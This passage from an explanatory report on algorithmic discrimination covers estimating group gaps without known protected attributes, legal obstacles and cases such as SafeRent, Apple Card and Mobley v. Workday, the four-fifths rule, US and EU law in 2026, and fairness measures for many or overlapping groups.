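so *p* is 30%. If the program labels 560 of 1,000 refused applicants as women, the same calculation gives 60%. The approval rates are then 300 / 900 = 33% for women and 700 / 1,100 = 64% for men, a gap of 30 points. Without the correction, the gap would appear to be only 18 points. Assigning people to groups can therefore understate a gap as well as exaggerate it. In practice, the program's error rates may differ between approved and refused applicants, so the analyst should measure them separately.

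Fabris and colleagues tested several methods on three datasets. In one experiment, they changed the share of each group among the people a model approved or refused, so that the gap in the test data differed from the gap in the sample with known groups. These were the average errors in the estimated gap, in percentage points:

| Method | Adult (sex) | COMPAS (race) | Taiwanese credit cards (sex) |
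|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the groups' shares haven't changed | 39.7 | 34.9 | 33.4 |
| Assign each person to a group | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 |
| Count each person partly in each group | 29.9 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Best quantification method | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

The best method repeatedly adjusts people's probabilities and the estimated group sizes until the two agree. It did far better than the alternatives, but an estimate that is off by 17 or 19 points would be useless in most investigations. The COMPAS test used only six attributes, such as age and prior offenses, which may carry too little information about race. The experiment was also a severe test, because on Adult the gap was about 30 points in the sample with known groups but ranged from −70 to 90 points in the test data. A bank whose applicants change slowly could expect smaller errors.

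Fabris and colleagues also showed that a method can estimate a gap between groups accurately while being poor at identifying any one person's group. This matters for privacy, because a company could otherwise misuse the method to infer individual customers' race or sex. But the company still needs some people whose group it knows, and the volunteers who disclose this may not resemble its other customers.

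### Five obstacles to legal proof

Direct discrimination is the easiest kind to describe in court. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), for example, alleged that recruiting software used by the company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the case ended in a settlement. Most of the 15 actions are less simple. Chien and colleagues identify five areas where research doesn't yet give investigators what they need:

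| Gap in research | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding an equally accurate but less discriminatory model | Black homeowners say State Farm's software subjects their insurance claims to more scrutiny |
| Following bias from one model to another | Tenants objected that SafeRent used credit scores to calculate its own scores |
| Measuring disparate impact | New York investigated whether the Apple Card discriminated against women |
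| Working with incomplete information | Companies may keep poor records or withhold them |
| Dealing with missing protected attributes | Allstate didn't know its customers' race |

These 15 actions aren't a random sample. Chien and colleagues searched legal databases and the web up to May 2025, but many US court and agency records are not in any database, and settlements often include little detail about how an algorithm worked.

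The SafeRent case shows how bias can pass from one score to another. Black and Hispanic applicants tend to have lower credit scores, partly because of past discrimination, and SafeRent used those scores to rate prospective tenants. The tenants who sued also argued that the software ignored their housing vouchers, which guarantee part of the rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores voucher holders.

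In the Apple Card case, the New York regulator used regression and found no unlawful discrimination. For each complaint, the bank behind the card could cite factors such as credit score, income and missed payments. This is good evidence against direct discrimination but weaker evidence against indirect discrimination, because a credit score can reflect earlier unfair decisions, as an employee's work experience did in the study by Bohren and colleagues.

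### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

In a US disparate-impact case, the plaintiffs first show that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately. The company can reply that it needs the practice for its business. The plaintiffs can still win if they show that another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm.

For algorithms, this means searching among the many models that are about equally accurate. Statisticians call this abundance of models the Rashomon effect. Suppose a bank's model is correct for 85% of borrowers and has a 30-point gap between men and women. If another model is also 85% accurate but has a 12-point gap, the bank will find it hard to argue that it needs the first one.

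Chien and colleagues criticize the existing ways to find such a model. Training a single model under a fairness constraint may reduce its accuracy, while trying many models takes a lot of computing and may still miss the best one. Separate cutoffs for men and women are effective and need little computing, but they are open to the usual legal objection to using an applicant's sex.

The parties also have to agree on what "equally accurate" means. If two models give different predictions for 100 of 1,000 test cases, chance could easily produce a one-percentage-point difference in their accuracy. Someone who tries hundreds of models and keeps the fairest will probably choose one that looks fairer on the test cases than it is. As with rule mining, the remedy is to check the chosen model on new data.

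The company is in a much better position to run this search, because it has the data and can train new models. Some legal scholars argue that companies must therefore look for alternatives themselves in many situations. If plaintiffs have to search instead, they first need a court to make the company disclose enough data.

### The four-fifths rule

Many computer scientists reduce disparate impact to the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate is "substantially" lower than another's if the ratio of the two is below 80%. The rule comes from EEOC guidelines on employment, and the EEOC calls it "merely a rule of thumb" that may be unsuitable in some circumstances. Chien and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Elizabeth Watkins and Jiahao Chen accuse fairness researchers of confusing the rule with the law. Žliobaitė's statement that US courts treat a ratio below 80% as discriminatory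 is therefore too strong.

The ratio ignores the number of people. If an employer hires four of five men and three of five women, the ratio is 75%, but one different decision would make the rates equal. If a lender approves 95% of men and 85% of women, the ratio is 89% and passes the test, although 100,000 female applicants would receive 10,000 fewer loans than at the men's rate. Courts generally want evidence that a gap is statistically significant, that it is large enough to matter, and that the disputed practice caused it.

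### Mobley v. Workday

The main pending US case concerns Workday, whose software more than 10,000 businesses use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

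In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, lists disability discrimination and violations of California employment law among the allegations. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge replied that this argument could leave the California company subject to "the laws of all 50 states", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

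The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether the software discriminated. To prove that it did, the plaintiffs will probably need records of how it treated other applicants, which only Workday and its customers have.

### The law in late 2026

US federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact. An April 2025 executive order directed them to give such cases low priority, and the CFPB removed the effects test from its lending rules in July 2026, though opponents are challenging that change in court. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an agency can't abolish it by changing a regulation, and private plaintiffs like Mobley can still sue.

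Some states and cities have passed their own laws. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias, and Illinois has a law against discrimination by AI in employment. In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law that would require developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was planned to take effect in 2026. Chien and colleagues note that similar proposals have met resistance in other states and from the Trump administration.

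In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for possible biases and take suitable measures. These duties don't take effect for such uses until December 2, 2027, the date set by amending regulation 2026/1744, according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026). The Act doesn't specify how to measure bias, so a developer might choose statistical parity, equalized odds or another criterion.

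The AI Act also addresses the missing attributes. EU data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin and health. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as artificial records, would not be enough, and they must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Sex and age don't count as especially sensitive, so developers don't need this exception to test for sex or age bias.

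European plaintiffs can use a statistical gap, like the result of a situation test, as prima facie evidence of discrimination, but someone has to find the gap first. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a customer a loan. The customer doesn't see why, and can't tell whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. The bank may not know either. Even if the customer finds a gap, the bank can argue that it is objectively justified, and the outcome is hard to predict because the law sets no exact standard.

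### Many, small and overlapping groups

Most fairness measures compare two groups and two outcomes, but real decisions often involve more. Analysts commonly compare each group in turn with everyone else. Grazioso and colleagues show that such simplifications distort the results.

Suppose a bank approves 20% of applicants from group A, 50% from group B and 80% from group C, and the groups are equally large. Comparing B with everyone else shows no gap, because B's rate is the average of the other two, even though B is 30 points behind C. Comparing either A or C with everyone else shows a gap of 45 points, although the gap between A and C is 60. Comparing every pair of groups avoids both problems.

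Combining outcomes can also hide unfairness. A lender might offer good terms, standard terms or nothing. Among applicants who deserve standard terms, its model correctly classifies 80% of men and 80% of women. It gives the other 20% of men good terms and refuses the other 20% of women. Accuracy is equal, although the errors help men and harm women. Grazioso and colleagues therefore propose measures that compare each type of error separately.

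Grazioso and colleagues find that statistical parity and equalized odds, which conflict in yes-or-no decisions when base rates differ, can both hold under very specific conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes. For example, suppose 50% of men repay a loan early, 20% repay late and 30% default, while the figures for women are 20%, 50% and 30%. A model that identifies likely defaulters but doesn't distinguish early payers from late ones can meet both criteria and still be useful to the bank.

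Combining protected attributes quickly produces very small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two categories of disability make 80 combinations. Even if a bank's 10,000 applicants were spread equally across them, each combination would contain only 125 people, and an approval rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Real groups are far less equal in size. Grazioso and colleagues still calculate a separate rate for each combination, whereas Kearns and colleagues give small groups less weight.

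The difficulty is worse when the auditor also has to guess who belongs to a group. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 applicants belong to a small minority. A program correctly labels 90 of them as members but also mislabels 2% of everyone else, or 198 people, as members. More than two-thirds of the people it labels as members are therefore not in the minority. If the bank approves 30% of the minority and 60% of other applicants, the auditor will measure an approval rate of about 51% for the supposed minority, and a gap of about 9 points instead of the true 30.

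Some groups are not on any list of protected attributes. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes Dutch car insurers that charged customers more if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. A program that searches for unusual outcomes could find these customers without knowing anything about them in advance. But EU equality directives protect only listed characteristics, so these customers would have a claim under the directives only if the letter was a proxy for a listed characteristic, such as ethnic origin.
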